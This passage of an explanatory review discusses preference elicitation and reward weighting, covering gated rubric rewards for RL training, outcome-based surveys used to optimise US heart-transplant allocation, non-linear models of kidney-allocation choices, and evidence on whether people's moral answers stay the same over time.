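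In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a gate to stop high scores on some criteria from making up for low scores on essential ones. They label each criterion essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. The reward is the usual weighted sum, but it drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. On questions about images, their full method beat training with simple answer-checking by 0.8 to 1.7 points across three sets of training data. The method also changed several other things, so these gains don't measure the effect of the gate alone.

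Gates are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose an answer meets five essential criteria and the judge recognises each one correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the judge will wrongly mark at least one criterion as unmet 23% of the time, and the answer will score zero.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, therefore use a softer rule. If one criterion makes sense only when others are met, they calculate its adjusted score as

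$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left[\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's original score for criterion $i$, and $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score of each criterion $j$ that criterion $i$ depends on. If criterion $j$ fails, criterion $i$ keeps a share $\lambda_{ji}$ of its credit, which is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ would no longer apply.

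This suits the answer that carefully describes the side effects of the wrong medicine. Suppose the judge scores the warning about side effects 0.9 but gives only a 0.3 probability that the medicine is right. A weighted sum counts the full 0.9, while a hard gate that treats 0.3 as a failure gives the warning no credit. With a strong dependency, the soft rule gives 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40.

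Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each rule. Averaged over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, the soft rule scored 72.6, the weighted sum 66.4 and hard gating 64.0. The order was the same with Llama-3.1-8B. These benchmarks also use rubrics, so the gains may not carry over to people's overall judgments.

A hard gate is also a strong claim about values, because it means that no improvement elsewhere can make up for a failure. This may be right for an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, but a developer should check whether people treat a criterion as essential. In HUMAINE, when one model was rated better on trust, ethics and safety but the other won on everything else, 94% of people's definite choices went to the other model.

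## Should people judge individual decisions or overall outcomes?

The questions so far have asked people to compare single options, such as two medical answers or two jobs. When an algorithm will use the weights to make thousands of decisions, people can judge the overall results instead. For example, over 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, and allocation rules determine who is offered each one. Researchers can ask people which patient should come first, or what the whole system should achieve, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list, longer survival, fairer access or shorter transport distances.

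In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that people should judge a system's results rather than its ranking of patients, and they tried this with heart transplants. They call the ranking the means and the results the ends, a distinction that Dickerson and Sandholm drew for kidney exchange in 2015.

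### Questions about patients

A newer US system, continuous distribution, already applies to lungs and is under consideration for hearts. It scores each patient with a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected benefit and distance from the donor. The weights come from an exercise, open to anyone, that uses the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). A participant might have to decide whether blood type or distance matters more for ranking patients, all else being equal. In the official description that Zilberstein and colleagues quote, the question doesn't specify how large a difference in distance to imagine, so the answers may suffer from the range effect.

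In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with one another. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Freedman and colleagues (2020) used the preferences people expressed in choosing between patients to break ties in such an exchange.

The objection to both kinds of question is that they mix what people want with what they believe about how to get it. Suppose someone wants as many years of life as possible from each heart and gives medical urgency a large weight. A very sick patient may live only a short time after the operation, so this weight could reduce the years gained from each heart. Distance raises a similar problem. A donor heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, so a long journey increases the risk of wasting it, but a wider search finds more patients who could benefit.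 A simulation based on past transplants can estimate these effects much better than a survey participant. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore ask people only about outcomes and let an optimisation program choose the policy.

Interviews about kidney allocation show this mixture in people's reasoning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 Americans who should receive a kidney and why. Most thought time on the waiting list should count, but for different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign of medical urgency, and others thought it fair that whoever had waited longest should go first. For the first group, waiting time is a means that a better measure of urgency could replace, while the second group treats it as an end. A single weight on waiting time can't show which of these reasons a person has.

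### Questions about outcomes

In the heart study, participants compared two sets of results for the whole country. The next table shows one of the questions, the range of each scale, and the average weights the study produced.

| Outcome | Range | Average weight | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
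| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 1,000 to 0 | 0.04 | 854 | 805 |

Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call". The screen also showed the percentages as numbers of people, so participants could see that B meant 692 fewer deaths a year.

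The survey program starts with every possible set of six weights that sum to 1 and removes those that conflict with the answers. If a participant prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$, it keeps only the weights for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i (x_i - y_i) \ge -\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for error, set at 0.01. The program then takes a central point among the remaining weights as its estimate and builds the next question so that the two outcomes would tie under that estimate. Either answer removes a substantial share of the remaining weights.

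The first reader of the ibuprofen answers, who gives errors 2.5 times the weight of reading time, shows why this is efficient. The first question could offer a choice between removing all four errors and saving all five minutes, which would be equally attractive if the weights were equal. The reader prefers to remove the errors, so the ratio is above 1. If the new estimate is 3, the next question offers a choice between removing one error and saving 3.75 minutes. The reader prefers to save the time, so the ratio is below 3. When the third question offers a choice between removing one error and saving 2.5 minutes, the reader prefers to remove the error. After three answers, we know that avoiding an error is worth between 2.5 and 3.75 minutes to this reader. Randomly chosen pairs would often have an obvious winner, so the answers would add no information.

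After at most 30 such questions, the program switches to a second method if the estimate is not yet precise enough. It asks the participant to rank small samples of outcomes, and uses the rankings to rule out many other outcomes as the participant's favourite. This second stage guarantees a chosen level of precision if the answers are consistent and the participant's values really are a weighted sum. The researchers chose a level equivalent to an angle of about 3 degrees between the true and estimated weights. In simulations with very noisy answers, the error stayed below about 20 degrees, which is roughly the angle between the first reader's weights and equal weights.

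The weighted sum is partly a practical necessity. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we assume only that people never prefer less of a good thing, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

### What the heart survey found

Twenty-six people from academic communities, 14 of them with doctorates, finished the survey. They answered an average of 39.8 questions, ranging from 17 to 74. Another 22 people gave up after an average of about eight questions. The group is too small and unusual for its weights to show what Americans want from heart allocation.

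The weights do have a clear meaning, however. On average, people valued one more life year per donor heart as much as about 3.9 percentage points of survival on the waiting list. Given the totals shown on the screen, preventing one death on the list was worth about 18 life years gained through transplants. People can discuss whether that rate is right much more easily than they can discuss a weight on blood type. The averages don't show how much people disagreed, though. The weights given to hard-to-match patients had a standard deviation of 0.16, larger than their average of 0.10.

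Each participant then compared ten random pairs of outcomes as a test. Their own fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding those that were "too close to call". The first figure rises to 91.2% if a prediction also counts as correct when the weights put the wrong outcome ahead by up to 0.1. That margin is generous, since the average weights put options A and B in the table only 0.084 apart, despite the 692 deaths.

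Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, which could in principle pick up rules that a weighted sum misses. For these 13 people, fitted linear weights predicted 82.3% of the 130 test answers. The best language model predicted 73.1% without the fitted weights and 79.2% with them. The weights alone beat that higher score by only four answers, which is weak evidence that they are better. But the explanations seem to have contained little that these models could use to improve on the weights.

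### What 0.66 and 0.95 measure

Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights as the goal for a new allocation policy. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the rest of that year. They compared it with the current policy, a policy that always picks the patient who would gain the most life years, and an ideal policy given advance knowledge of which hearts and patients will arrive.

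| Result | Current policy | Most life years | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
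| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Weighted score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The competitive ratio is a policy's weighted score divided by the best possible score with perfect foresight. The optimised policy gets 95% of that best score, and the current policy gets 66%.

These ratios show that the optimisation worked, but not that questions about outcomes reveal people's values better than questions about patients. The score uses the weights that the survey produced, so a policy optimised for those weights could come close to the best possible score even if the weights were wrong. The current policy, which sorts patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, was not designed to maximise this score. Testing whether questions about outcomes work better would require a comparison with a policy based on AHP weights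 or on choices between patients, which the study doesn't include.

The survey answers also contributed little to the improvement. About nine-tenths of the optimised policy's lead over the current one comes from life years, which the researchers estimated with statistical survival models. Maximising life years alone gives a ratio of 0.92 without any survey. The survey weights mainly raised transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups. Since the optimised policy does better than the current one on everything except distance, most people would prefer it whatever their exact weights.

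The size of the ratios also depends on where each scale starts, which is arbitrary. The life-year scale starts at 5 and the survival scale at 50%, for example, but people's answers depend only on the differences between outcomes. If every scale started at zero and each year or percentage point kept its value, the same results would give the current policy a ratio of about 0.84 and the optimised policy about 0.98. The ranking would be the same, but the current policy would look much less bad.

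Researchers could test this better by collecting both kinds of answers from the same people, optimising a policy for each kind, and asking which policy people preferred without revealing how either was made. Showing them only national statistics would favour the policy based on outcome weights, so they would also need to see a sample of the individual decisions each policy makes.

### Values that the statistics leave out

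One reason to ask about patients is that people may understand individual cases better than aggregate statistics. It is easier to imagine a parent of two who has spent seven years on dialysis than to know how to feel about a survival rate of 67%. This is plausible, but the heart study did not test it. The 22 people who gave up may have found the statistics confusing, or just found the survey too long.

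A deeper objection is that some values concern the decision itself. In the kidney interviews, some people wanted to give lower priority to patients whose past drinking had contributed to their illness, or who had committed serious crimes. Others thought this would be wrong, or that counting a patient's children was unfair to people without any. Two policies could produce identical figures for all six outcomes in the heart study even if one penalised former drinkers and the other ignored their history. Someone who objects to the penalty could not express that objection by comparing outcomes. Keswani and colleagues note that fairness and responsibility for past conduct do not fit easily into a theory that judges decisions by their expected results, although some philosophers have tried to include them.

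The heart study includes fairness as transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups. These rates measure how organs are distributed between groups, not whether the system may hold a patient's past against them. To learn people's values on questions like that, it seems necessary to ask them about individual cases. Their answers could determine which facts about a patient the algorithm is allowed to use, and outcome weights could then guide the optimisation within those limits.

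### Do people add up the attributes?

Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. An additive model can represent these rules even though a linear one can't, because its value function for each attribute can include a step or a curve.

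Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn such rules from a person's choices. It first transforms each attribute, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", and then combines the results:

$$P(\text{choose patient 1}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i \left[ h_i(x_{1i}) - h_i(x_{2i}) \right]\right)$$

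The functions $h_i$ are the learned transformations, and $\sigma$ converts the total difference into a probability. This is an additive model with flexible value functions. In a second version, the transformation of one attribute can depend on the level of another, so preferential independence need not hold.

One participant's choices fitted this second version. In the fitted model, the years of life a patient would gain mattered to this participant only if the patient had no dependents. A linear model cannot represent that rule because it gives life years the same weight for every patient. A participant checking the linear model would therefore see life years counted for patients with dependents, where they had not used that reason.

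The richer model hardly improved predictions, though. In two sets of real kidney choices, it predicted 90% of each person's held-out answers, while ordinary logistic regression predicted 90% in one set and 89% in the other. The gap was wider for simulated people programmed to use thresholds and similar rules, with the richer model at 89% and logistic regression at 85%. For the participant with the unusual rule, the figures were 78% and 76%. As with the flat maximum, a wrong model can predict most choices correctly when many of the pairs are easy. So the accuracy of linear weights in the heart study is poor evidence that people's values are additive. Cousins and colleagues think their model is mainly useful for explaining choices, but they have not yet tested this by asking people whether they recognise their own reasoning in it.

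### Moral choices that change

People also change their answers about patients. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. For pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, people gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time. For three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

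How often people departed from their usual choice depended on how close the two patients' scores were under the weights fitted to each person's choices. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these departures, because people took longer over them. The number of differences between the patients doesn't seem to explain them either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five attributes, just like the three controversial ones.

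Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more often when the attributes were evenly divided.

It is harder to tell whether people's values had changed. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of all possible pairs, compared with 77.7% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person would appear even if that person's values had stayed the same. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions agreed only 89.3% of the time, because one session has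 too few answers to identify the rule exactly. Random errors in people's answers would lower the agreement further.

*Moral Change or Noise?* has somewhat better evidence of real change. The models agreed less when the gap between two sessions was longer, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Constant random error would not produce this pattern. Some people also came to rely more on whichever attribute they considered most important. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a developer should use their later answers, or they may have become tired, in which case the earlier ones are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

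Unstable answers are a particular problem for adaptive surveys, which ask about close calls. If the first reader had mistakenly chosen to avoid the error on the second ibuprofen question, a program that didn't allow for mistakes would have ruled out every ratio below 3, including the true one. All its later questions would then have been about the wrong weights.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared adaptive questions with random ones in simulations. Preferences could be learned faster with adaptive questions when the noise was small, and one adaptive method kept this advantage even when answers were least reliable on close calls. The advantage disappeared when the model was badly wrong, for example when it used linear weights but the simulated person used a decision tree. When preferences changed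 drastically and there were many attributes, adaptive questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse, because they depended on earlier answers that no longer applied.

The heart survey allowed for small errors, but it did not ask participants the same questions again later. Answers about outcomes may be more consistent over time than answers about patients, because people don't have to guess a policy's effects. But they may also be less consistent, because people have to weigh six national statistics at once in each question.
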